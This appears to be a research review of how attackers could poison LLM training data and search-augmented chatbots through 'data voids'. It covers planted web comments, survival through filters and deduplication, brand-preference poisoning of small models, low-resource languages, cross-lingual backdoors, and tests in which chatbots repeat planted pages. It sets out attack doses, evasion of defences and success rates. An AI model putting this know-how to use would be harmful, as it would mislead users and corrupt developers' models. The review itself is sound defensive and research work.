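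Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is a larger share than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that takes comments, about 70 million pages in a crawl of two billion. An attacker would need far fewer comments on a topic with little written about it, since a few hundred surviving comments could outnumber everything else on the subject.

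The team also combines its estimate with the 250 documents that taught Souly and colleagues' models to write gibberish, and concludes that an attacker would have to try to plant text on 100,000 to a million pages. This mixes two very different kinds of text, since those documents held about 1,700 tokens each and a 37-word comment holds about 50.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Advertisements proved almost useless for planting text in crawled copies of other people's pages. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages, and none contained a text advertisement. About 93% were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of them held frames from another site, whose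 contents do not become part of the page's text. A few slots contained text, all of it generated by Google or left over from program code. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which the site's owner has to approve.

Some developers add a further step, in which a language model rewrites web pages into cleaner prose for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes one such dataset, with 486 billion tokens. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase pages that had already passed the filters, one paragraph at a time. They tried planted text for each of the four attacks that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used:

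| Planted text | What had to survive | Pages on which it did |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

The harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, so the rewriting removed meaningless strings far more reliably than meaningful text. A false claim about Ulvexa is probably more like the brand claims than the triggers. The name would be as unusual a string as a trigger, but a paraphrase could hardly leave it out because it would be the subject of the sentence.

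### Effects on small models

Planted text does little for an attacker unless it changes the model's answers. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on Olmo 3's web data with small amounts of planted text added. The text favoured one brand in each of three pairs: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand or to the same answer with the brand names swapped.

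The table shows how many percentage points the preference moved compared with a clean model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

| Model size | 0.001% of the corpus | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0, then 1.8 | 9.5, then 5.5 | 18.6, then 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7, then 3.1 | 16.0, then 5.3 | 20.1, then 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5, then 4.2 | 15.1, then 2.9 | 19.6, then 4.9 |
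| 709 million | 11.1, then 1.5 | 17.6, then 2.7 | 20.7, then 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2, then 2.3 | 18.7, then 3.3 | 19.0, then 2.6 |

When the planted text was laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a corpus share of 0.001% moved the largest model's preference by 11.2 points, from 52.5% to 63.7%. Only 2.3 points remained after instruction tuning, and with 20 test questions per pair, a difference that small could be chance. Raising the share to 0.1% left almost the same effect after tuning. Plain text without labels, which looks more like an ordinary comment, moved the preference by 18.2 points at the 0.1% share, but none of that shift remained after tuning.

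In Zhang, Rando and colleagues' larger models, planted preferences survived a fuller post-training, so it is too early to conclude that large models lose them. It is unclear why the tuning here reduced the preference so much, since it contained nothing about the brands. It may have weakened the effect gradually, as clean training did with Souly and colleagues' backdoors, or it may have changed how the model answers questions in general.

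Text about Boeing and Airbus is plentiful, so it is surprising that planted text making up 0.001% of the corpus had so much effect before tuning. The exact comparisons may be rare even though the brands are famous, as with the Nile and the Yangtze, but the researchers did not test this explanation. It is consistent with the clean models starting close to 50%, with no strong preference to overcome. But they would also start there if the web held many evenly divided comparisons, or if such small models had failed to learn from the ones that exist. Counting the comparisons in the corpus would help show which explanation is right.

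The amount of planted text may matter more than its share, because the results track the amount more closely. The team trained each model on roughly 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage means 20 times as much planted text for the largest model as for the smallest. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although they made up only a tenth as large a share of its corpus. At 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens, the same two models moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. All the clean text came from the same source, so the amount of text about the brands presumably grew with the corpus, and the planted text's share of that topic would have fallen too.

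This is some of the best evidence that the number of planted documents matters even when competing text exists. But it is indirect, because larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide an effect of dilution.

Changing a preference appears to take more than 250 comments. The 0.001% dose in the largest model came to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. If 4% of posted comments reach the corpus, someone would have to post about 250,000 to match that dose. Fewer might be enough on a topic with no competing text, but nobody has measured how many.

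### Pages on an author's own site

Graf and colleagues list several limits. They tested one open pipeline, and the crawlers and filters of the large AI companies may behave differently. The filters keep only English text, so the estimate doesn't apply to a multilingual corpus, and the models were small. They also give no inclusion probability for pages that an author publishes on their own site, which would be the obvious place for 200 articles about Ulvexa.

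*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) partly fills that gap by following the output of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages that make little sense. Another, Poison Fountain, serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors.

Reddit users had disclosed eight web addresses running tools of this kind. Common Crawl had stored generated text from three of them, totaling 564 distinct documents in the first half of 2026. It had none from the other five, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because the site built its pages in the visitor's browser.

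The researchers then ran samples through reconstructions of the filtering steps behind three well-known datasets:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes pages stored by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Random pages from the raw crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Only 28% of the raw crawl was English, so an ordinary English page would be more likely to survive filtering than the third row suggests. But the choice of pipeline still matters more than whether the text is true. An inclusion probability measured on one pipeline could be wrong by a factor of hundreds for another.

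The team also checked its simulation against the released version of FineWeb. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in two of the crawls used to build FineWeb, and the team found one of those pages in the finished dataset. That is about what a 3% survival rate would produce, although a single page is weak confirmation.

According to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), what Common Crawl fetches is determined by its limits on pages per site and its thresholds for how well linked a site must be. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found that in one 2024 crawl, Common Crawl fetched nearly all the known pages of most sites, and that across 5.7 million sites, the proportion fetched had almost no correlation with page quality. So a small site that the crawler knows about may well be fetched whole. But both studies start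 with sites it has already visited, so the chance that it finds a new site with few links is unknown. Without that number, nobody can calculate the overall probability that a self-published page will be included.

### What defences would cost a thin topic

Existing filters are a poor defence against false claims because they check the form of a text. Strange text is easy to catch. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that a standard quality classifier rated all of the paper's artificial planted text as low quality. Fluent text is harder to catch. The DCLM classifier scored 43% of Poison Fountain's prose above its cut-off, compared with 11% of real English pages. Code with deliberate errors passed another pipeline 93.6% of the time, about as often as real code, though Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found defects in two thirds of a sample of it.

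Stricter filters of the same kind would mainly remove more genuine text. FineWeb's rules already reject 99.7% of real technical documentation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting pages by subject before filtering them, to keep technical pages that a standard pipeline would discard. A developer may not notice such losses on a rare subject. In *CuraWeb* (2026), the balance between broad subjects such as health and science stayed almost constant through filtering, but filtering could remove the only twelve pages on a rare disease without visibly changing the share of a category that large.

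**Deduplication** is widely used, and both studies tested it against planted text. In the simulation with comments, removing duplicate documents made no difference because each comment was on a different page. Olmo 3's data pipeline also removes long passages that recur across documents. The simulation omitted this step, but most comments are probably too short for it to catch. Deduplication worked against one tool that served a small pool of pages under many addresses, reducing 179 captures to 55 distinct documents. It removed only 16 of 525 captures from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, which generate new text for each page or visit.

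Most topics lose little from deduplication, since at least one copy of each text remains. But *MixtureVitae* (2025) does not remove near-copies across its whole collection, citing another team's report that doing so had discarded too much good text. On a topic with little coverage, deduplication can also favour the attacker. If fifty newspapers reprint one correction about Ulvexa and the attacker's 200 pages are all worded differently, the corpus could end up with 200 planted pages and one correction.

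**Limits on text from one source** are a proposed defense against poisoning that none of these studies tested. A limit on the total number of pages from each domain would have to be very low to affect a topic with little text. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, *Organize the Web* (2025) counted 18,500 web domains with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer. A limit of 1,000 pages would therefore affect about one domain in 800. It would not affect a site with 200 pages about Ulvexa, and it would not stop comments scattered over thousands of sites.

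Limiting how much text comes from each host can remove useful material from specialised collections. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic websites, half of the text from ordinary web pages comes from 37 hosts. The dataset records where each document came from so that users can limit the dominant hosts, but doing so would remove a lot of scholarly text. Crawlers' existing limits already have a similar effect. *Data Scout* (2026) found that specialist material on mathematics and astronomy is often deep within sites that Common Crawl has already discovered, on pages it does not reach.

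A limit for each topic would target planted text more precisely. If no site could supply more than ten documents about one subject, only ten of the 200 Ulvexa pages would remain, and their share of the topic against ten sceptical pages would fall from 95% to 50%. But many honest subjects also have a single source. For example, one local history society may have written nearly everything about a village, and this rule would delete most of it. An attacker with several sites could also get around the limit more easily than the society could.

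**Provenance checks** use information about where a text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to flag new comments, but they tested neither. The first would penalise good articles that have an open comment form underneath, and the second would flag every lively discussion. Olmo 3 does nearly the opposite of the second, because Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recent of any near-identical copies, so a page with a newly planted comment would tend to replace the older copy without it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest watching online communities for announcements of poisoning tools, since Reddit posts had revealed all three addresses whose output they found. This would remove little genuine text, but it only works against people who announce what they are doing.

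**Treating comments separately** is another untested proposal from Graf and colleagues. A developer could delete comments before filtering, or score them separately from the article above them. Deleting them all would stop planted text from entering through comments, but it would also remove much of what ordinary people know about discontinued products, rare illnesses and small places, which may exist only in replies on a forum or under a blog post. Scoring them separately would lose less, though a short, fluent false claim might still pass. Website owners could instead require accounts, limit how fast people post, or moderate more actively. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments in the team's count, so changing its default settings could have a large effect without removing text from the corpus.

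Rewriting removed about a third of the false claims in the test, but a rewriting model can't single out false claims and instead drops whatever it rates as unimportant. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) found that rewritten versions of long medical notes could retain as little as 30% of the facts, and that the models sometimes invented names and dates. Such losses could be worse for a subject with ten pages in the corpus than for one with ten thousand, where another page probably repeats the missing fact.

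More careful rewriting reduces this damage. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained a small model to rewrite text faithfully, and its versions kept 95% of the key points. It would presumably keep most planted claims too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoning survives defences that filter or rewrite the data.

Developers may also filter less as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) trained models on small samples of Common Crawl and found that, with a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered text gave better results than any of five filtered versions. It estimates that the same could hold for a full-sized corpus at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run it cites. If a developer dropped all the filters in the comment study, the inclusion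 probability would rise from 0.13% to 2.4%.

Mohri and colleagues accept that false text resembling good text could still do harm, but argue that Common Crawl contains little of it. For questions on astronomy, biology, genetics and world religions, they found at least ten times as many documents supporting the correct answer as contradicting it. Those are established academic subjects, though, and a data void has no such majority of correct documents.

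## Observed cases in languages with little text online

In some languages, nearly every subject is a data void. Most of the online text already comes from a few people or a translation program, usually with no harm intended. These languages let researchers observe what happens when a few sources dominate. They are also relevant to the suggestion in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that an attacker could saturate a small language more easily than English.

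### How much text each language has

Common Crawl detects the main language of each page it stores and publishes each language's share of the pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically compiled report, lists these shares for the August 2026 crawl. In it, 122 languages each have less than 0.1% of the pages. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers and 0.0127% of the pages, and Amharic has about 35 million and 0.0046%. In a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, that is about 270,000 pages in Gujarati and 98,000 in Amharic. The shares of eight languages, including Cherokee and Kashmiri, round to 0.0000%.

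These statistics leave out most of the world's 7,000 or so languages, because the detection software that Common Crawl uses can identify only 160. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, used software that can identify 1,880. They processed 96 crawls from 2013 to April 2024 into a corpus of 5 billion documents, which covers 1,868 combinations of language and script and leaves out English. (Uzbek in Cyrillic letters counts separately from Uzbek in Latin letters.)

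The table compares English with some smaller languages. The last column gives the number of new documents that would equal half of the existing text.

| Language | Words | Documents | Documents equal to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 11.5 trillion | no figure | about 11.5 billion |
| Catalan | 8.3 billion | 17.1 million | 8.6 million |
| Amharic | 240 million | 428,000 | 214,000 |
| Faroese | 95 million | no figure | about 95,000 |
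| Each of the 642 smallest | no figure | 100 or fewer | 50 or fewer |

The English figure is an estimate from EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*, and the Faroese figure is from the University of the Faroe Islands' *FineWeb-2-fao*. For both, the last column assumes 500 words per document, close to the Catalan average.

So an attacker who added 50 documents would have written at least a third of the total text in about a third of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, and 500 documents would be enough in three quarters of them. Faroese and Amharic are much harder to dominate as a whole, but an attacker would rarely need to dominate a whole language. If one Amharic document in 100,000 discussed children's supplements, there would be about four documents on that topic.

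Other multilingual collections are similarly lopsided. *DCAD-2000* (2025) classifies only 155 of its 2,282 languages as having a high or medium amount of text.

### Wikipedia editions without fluent writers

Scots is a close relative of English spoken in Scotland. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that one American teenager, who did not speak Scots, had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia. Many were essentially English with altered spellings and some words replaced. The whole edition now has about 34,000 articles and three administrators.

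The Greenlandic Wikipedia had even fewer people to check it. About 60,000 people speak the language, but only one or two Greenlanders contributed in two decades. Kenneth Wehr, a German enthusiast who began managing the edition around 2021, started by deleting almost everything, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). People who did not speak Greenlandic had used machine translation to write much of the edition, and Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes the result as full of grammatical errors, meaningless words and factual absurdities. Only people who did not speak the language would have taken many of the pages for Greenlandic. In 2025 the Wikimedia movement decided to close the edition because it risked harming the language and lacked real users.

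Greenlandic is probably not unusual. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions told MIT Technology Review that they estimated 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Nobody appears to have made a systematic count.

Machine translation is common outside Wikipedia too. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that had at least one translation elsewhere on the web. About 57% of them existed in three or more languages, and the low quality of these sentences suggested that software had translated most of them. The 57% is a share of sentences that had a translation, not of all web text. But they also concluded that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages for which translation software exists.

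The teenager and the translation users were not trying to influence language models, and they did not need to be well funded or well organised to supply much of the online text in a language. Text supplied this way does not necessarily enter a training corpus.

### How pipelines treat scarce text

A multilingual pipeline first has to identify each page's language, and a low error rate isn't enough when a language is rare. Let *x* be the language's true share of the crawl, *r* the fraction of its pages that the software recognises, and *f* the fraction of all other pages that it wrongly assigns to the language. The fraction of pages with the label that really are in the language is then

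- precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

If one page in a million is in the language, and the software recognises 95% of those pages but wrongly assigns that language to one in 10,000 other pages, then more than 99% of the pages it labels as that language are something else.

Most of the documents a corpus assigns to a language with little text online can be in some other language. Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to check random documents labelled as one of three languages, before and after an extra filter that looked for words distinctive to each language. The filter raised the share that was correctly labelled from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, which is spoken in northern Iran, and from under 2% to only 4% for Moroccan Arabic. FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents in Moroccan Arabic, but if the 4% rate holds for all of them, only about 98,000 are in that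 language. The corpus also lists half a billion words of Middle High German, which people stopped writing around 1500, so most of that text is surely mislabelled too.

An attacker may therefore face much weaker competition in a small language than the document counts suggest. But weak language identification could also remove planted text along with other text. The cut-off that worked best for Swahili discarded nearly two thirds of the pages the software had labelled as Swahili.

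A small Wikipedia can affect a much larger corpus, as happened with Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers. The FineWeb2 pipeline initially labeled 2 terabytes of text as Dagbani, a tenth of the size of the finished dataset. Most of this text was English and German. A filter was supposed to remove such mistakes by requiring each page to contain at least two very common Dagbani words, but the list of common words came from the Dagbani Wikipedia. Some articles there had been copied from English and not yet translated, so the list included English words. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the filter removed over 99% of the text labeled as Dagbani.

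The team noticed the error because 2 terabytes was implausibly large for Dagbani. A less obvious error might have stayed in the dataset. FineWeb2 also uses each language's Wikipedia to set the cut-offs for some quality filters, such as the one for average word length. The cleaning step removes articles in English or in the wrong script, but it wouldn't necessarily remove bad Greenlandic. If most of a Wikipedia edition is poor machine translation, that text could set the filters' standard for normal writing in the language.

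In 70% of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, more than half the documents come from sites devoted to Wikipedia or the Bible, mostly the Bible. So a few sources already dominate the text in most small languages. Bible translators at least tend to know the language, but scripture contains nothing about vaccines or a local election, so anyone who writes about those subjects in that language has no competition.

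Each document may also have more influence when text is scarce, because developers can train on it repeatedly. FineWeb2 removes near-copies but records how many there were, then repeats some documents up to ten times. The number of repetitions depends on how often the filters rejected documents with that many copies. In French, the filters rejected pages with no copies or very many copies more often, so FineWeb2 mainly repeated pages with a moderate number. In the fine-tuning experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model learned plausible falsehoods about as well from a smaller set of repeated documents as from a larger set. Repetition might therefore partly make up for a small number of planted documents, though nobody seems to have tested this in a language with little text online.

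Few people can notice problems. Penedo and colleagues tuned their pipeline on nine languages, all with far more text than Greenlandic, and only 84 of the 197 tests available for those languages gave a useful signal. Many tests in other languages are themselves machine translations of English ones. Common Crawl, which has said that its staff speak only a handful of languages, asked the public for links to non-English pages, and 67 people contributed in about a year. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduced a test of language identification on web pages in 109 languages, which should make at least some labelling errors easier to find.

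### Errors of grammar and changes of belief

Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, expects the flaws of small Wikipedias to show up in language models. This is plausible because those editions make up much of the text available for training in their languages. But no published study appears to have traced a chatbot's bad Scots or Greenlandic to particular articles, or trained the same model with and without them. The cases are strong evidence that a few authors can dominate a language's text, but weaker evidence of how this affects a model.

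These cases are also mainly evidence about grammar and vocabulary. Every sentence in a badly written article is an example of how the language works, whatever the article is about, so someone who writes 20,000 articles in false Scots has supplied 20,000 articles' worth of examples of Scots grammar. A false belief the same person held about printers might have appeared in only two of them. Someone who writes a large share of a language's text therefore has great influence over its common words and sentence patterns, but not necessarily over any one belief.

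The false statements in these editions also differ from an attacker's, which would repeat one claim. A translation program may well mistranslate a word the same way each time, so its vocabulary errors are probably fairly consistent, but its factual absurdities are more likely to vary from sentence to sentence. In Krestnikov's experiments, models preferred correct solutions to random errors but not to one consistent false rule. The accidental cases don't show how a model would respond to an attacker's repeated claim.

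A deliberate campaign to get a model to repeat a claim would need to produce text that makes sense to readers of the language. Machine translation makes this easy in languages where it works. In Greenlandic, much of the machine translation output was unintelligible, so poor translation, which makes accidental damage worse, may also give some protection against persuasive falsehoods.

### Facts and backdoors that cross languages

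Models don't learn each language in isolation, so text in a large language may correct a local falsehood. An Olmo model recalled some Catalan facts despite their rarity, and Liu, Wang and colleagues mostly attribute this to transfer from English. The model also recalled between 134 and 373 such facts in each of the ten other non-English languages, compared with seven in English.

Transfer from English began early. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, recall of these rare facts passed 60% within the first 20,000 of 400,000 training steps. But the facts that transferred mostly had a small set of possible answers, such as continents and religions. Languages written in the Latin alphabet benefited more widely, for instance on people's citizenship, where the country's name often looks similar to the English one. Overall, most languages remained well behind English.

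The researchers compared the model's internal representation of each question with that of its English translation to see what distinguished the facts that transferred. The two were more alike for the rare facts that the model got right than for those it got wrong. But they also grew more alike during training for the facts it got wrong, and its answers did not improve, so a close match with English did not guarantee recall.

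Models may also transfer facts into small languages from languages other than English. Recall of rare facts in Ukrainian improved along almost the same curve as in Russian, which suggests that facts also pass between languages that share an alphabet. A topic share for a small language should perhaps include text in larger neighbouring languages. If false claims transfer in the same way, a campaign to spread them in a larger language could also reach speakers of the smaller one.

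It is unknown how much transfer from larger languages protects Greenlandic or Faroese, because the smallest of the 12 languages in the study was Catalan, which has 17 million documents in FineWeb2. Transfer also requires accurate text on the topic in a larger language, and very few people write in English about, for example, a Faroese village council.

Backdoors can also cross languages. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the instruction-tuning data for one or two languages and left the data for the others clean. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in more than seven of 12 languages in models such as mT5 and GPT-4o. More capable models were more susceptible.

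Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation*, planted text in the training data for a low-resource language pair, then tested translation between larger languages. With less than 0.01% poisoned data, the attack succeeded 20% of the time on average. An attacker could thus use a small language to compromise a model that mostly serves speakers of large ones, and a developer who checks only the English data would miss the poisoned text.

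Neither experiment planted text on the web or in a general pretraining corpus. A translation model has to connect sentences across languages, so it may carry a backdoor from one language to another more readily than a chatbot trained on some Faroese text. Instruction tuning also uses far less text than pretraining, so each planted example can have a larger effect.

Slocum and colleagues and Churina and colleagues tested the transfer of false beliefs only from English into other languages. Nobody seems to have planted a claim in a small language and then asked the model about it in English. On most subjects, plentiful English text would compete with the claim, but on the village council, the claim might be the only account the model had.

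## Tests and incidents with deployed chatbots

A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training or found it through a search while answering. To exploit search, an attacker only has to get a page into the handful of results the chatbot reads for that question, while a page in a training corpus has to get past the developer's filters and then change what the model learns from billions of other documents. News reports often don't distinguish between these routes, but most of the well-known incidents involve search.

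### How to tell retrieval from training

The simplest way to check whether a chatbot learned something in training or found it online is to ask the same question again with web search switched off. If it still gives the same details, it almost certainly learned them in training. For a stricter test, a tester can run an open model on a computer with no internet connection. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cannot be tested this way because they work by summarising search results.

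Invented topics need specific details, because a model may make up an answer about a name it has never encountered. Before publishing anything, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 23 of their invented topics. Its answers described 17 as unfamiliar and related the other six to real concepts, and three of those six answers contained claims with no source. The team gave each page it wrote distinctive details that a model was very unlikely to produce by chance, such as the name of an invented professor.

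Cutoff dates can also rule out training as the source of a chatbot's claim. The web text in Olmo 3 ends in December 2024, so a claim first published in 2026 can't have come from that text. Cutoff dates can't rule out retrieval, because a chatbot can find an old page as easily as a new one.

Citations are imperfect evidence of where a chatbot's answer came from. Guerra and colleagues found five answers, all from Gemini, that used material from a planted page without linking to it, so a missing link doesn't indicate that the material came from training data. A link also doesn't prove that the cited page was the source. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research from Washington University in St. Louis that found cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews.

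Guerra and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's website sends the user's browser a log of the search queries the chatbot issued, the pages it retrieved and the pages it cited. They reported this to OpenAI, which removed some internal technical data but deliberately left the queries and page addresses visible. The other two chatbots in their study exposed no such log.

Finally, if a developer has released the training data, anyone with a suitable index can search it for the claim. A match shows only that the model could have learned the claim there. Testing whether it did requires training a second model without the matching documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions, and few people can afford that. If a commercial model's training data is private, searching an open corpus is only a rough substitute.

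### One page on each of 56 invented topics

In October 2026, Guerra and colleagues published the best controlled test of retrieval, which cost $1,080 in total. They invented 56 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, roughly eleven for each of the five types of data void. One claim, tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow, was that small aircraft are always red. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term the team made up. They published one page of 700 to 1,000 words about each claim and kept the subjects harmless in case a stranger came across a page.

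The pages went onto three kinds of site:

- High visibility: 20 pages on a domain more than six years old, which search engines already indexed automatically.
- Medium visibility: 21 pages on new sites that the team submitted to Google.
- Low visibility: 15 pages on new sites that the team left for search engines to discover.

After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and got 504 answers. Every question contained the claim's own terms because the researchers assumed that someone had already told the user about it.

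The attack counted as a success if the answer used the planted page or linked to it. This happened in 156 answers, or 31%. In 144 of them the chatbot cited the page for something it wrote, in five it used the content without citing it, and in seven it only listed the page among its sources. The table gives the success rate for each chatbot and kind of site.

| Chatbot | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
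|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

Without the low-visibility pages, the overall rate rises to 42.3%. The team's made-up terms had no competing text on any kind of site, so the zeros mean that dominating a topic wasn't enough by itself, and the search tool also had to know that the page existed. Some of the low-visibility pages might have turned up eventually, since 25 days is not long for a new site with no links.

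Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbots overall, and concluded that users could not reliably protect themselves by switching. That is true on average for this mix of sites, but in the table the differences between chatbots appear to depend on the site. Gemini was the most likely to show a page from the old domain and the least likely to show one from the new sites submitted to Google. The statistical analysis could not have detected this pattern because it estimated the effects of chatbot and site separately, with no term for how they combine.

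Results also varied by type of void. Claims attached to breaking news did best. Loaded questions, such as why governments are using 5G towers to push people into rural areas, did worst. This may be because they make the models more cautious, but the team couldn't test that. Page features that earlier researchers had linked to more citations made no detectable difference.

Results also varied a lot in ways that none of these factors explains. One page planted on the old domain said that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, and all nine answers about that claim cited the page. The page about 5G towers was on the same domain, but none of the nine answers on that topic used it. Differences between individual topics accounted for nearly 37% of the variation left over after the other factors, so the 31% average is a poor prediction for any particular void.

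The success rate includes answers that cited the planted page but expressed doubt about it, so it also does not measure how often users would have been misled. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 40 (26.8%) contained some warning or hedge about it. The other 109, about 22% of all the answers, passed on the material without any.

A sceptical question made a warning more likely, but had little effect on whether the planted page appeared. The success rate was 34% for excited questions, 31% for neutral ones and 28% for sceptical ones, and differences that small could be due to chance. Warnings appeared in 41% of the relevant answers to sceptical questions and 16% of those to neutral ones. When the team added more of the page's vocabulary to the neutral questions, the success rate rose from 31% to 39%. A user who has picked up more of the false story before asking is therefore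 somewhat more likely to have the chatbot repeat it.

None of this is evidence about training. The pages were less than a month old, and the version of ChatGPT that generated them also answered the questions, so it can't have been trained on them.

The study also has no comparison with well-covered topics, so it is hard to say how much the void itself contributed. Guerra and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would need to hold the topic constant, since success varied so much between topics, and that planting falsehoods about something like vaccines would raise ethical problems. They did include one claim linked to heavily covered news, a nonsensical story about a nail company and the Epstein case. It appeared in one answer out of nine, compared with 29% for medium-visibility pages in general. One would expect a lower rate for a well-covered subject, but this result comes from a single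 topic.

They regard their results as a lower bound because each topic had only one page. An attacker with pages on several sites could make a claim look independently confirmed.

### A hot-dog title and an invented disease

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a much less formal test, which he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the article's claims. The chatbots must have found the page by searching, because no developer trains and releases a model in a day.

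Germain had also written a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for the subject during the interview, Google's AI Overview described two of the officers he had made up.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the champion of a later contest, but the chatbot she tried to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now mentioned his title, including his own BBC article, which said the title was false. If he is right, a debunking article can make a chatbot more likely to repeat a false claim by adding to the pages that mention it. The warning labels in Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments had a loosely similar weakness.

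The claim did not last. According to Gizmodo, Google later answered that there were no prominent technology journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating. When pressed, it described a misinformation case involving an unnamed reporter. ChatGPT also seemed to have stopped repeating the claim. Either the companies stepped in or the publicity had filled the data void with accurate pages, both of which can happen quickly with search.

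In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania and posted fake preprints about it. Several chatbots went on to describe it as real. At first, her texts were the only ones that used the word, so their topic share was 1.

It is harder here than in the hot dog case to tell whether a chatbot's answer came from search or from training data. A chatbot that described bixonimania within weeks of the first posts almost certainly found them by searching. An answer from 2026 could come from either source, because the preprints had been online long enough to be crawled and used in training. A test with search switched off could distinguish the two, but the results would be harder to interpret now than in 2024 because articles exposing the hoax also use the word.

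### Fake shops and small brands

Companies have an incentive to fill gaps about their own products. Germain mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers about the best product in a category cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. Fraudsters have the same incentive, and a September 2026 test of shopping advice gives some idea of how often they benefit.

Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, with questions such as which websites sell them and whether they ship abroad. It collected 6,795 answers over two rounds (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). About 9% of the answers contained a risky site, meaning a shop that impersonated a brand, a seller of suspected counterfeits, or an abandoned web address that a fraudster could take over.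 The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

Of the chatbot answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% told the user to stay away, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Podqi sells protection against this problem, so it has an interest in high numbers. Its definition is also broad, since its count of answers with a risky site includes those that named the site to warn against it.

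The result most relevant to data voids is that risky sites appeared about half as often in answers about well-known brands as in answers about small ones. This would be expected if fake shops compete with genuine pages about the same brand, since small brands have fewer genuine pages. But the result compares brands by size rather than by the amount of text about them. Large companies may also get fake shops taken down faster, which would produce the same pattern.

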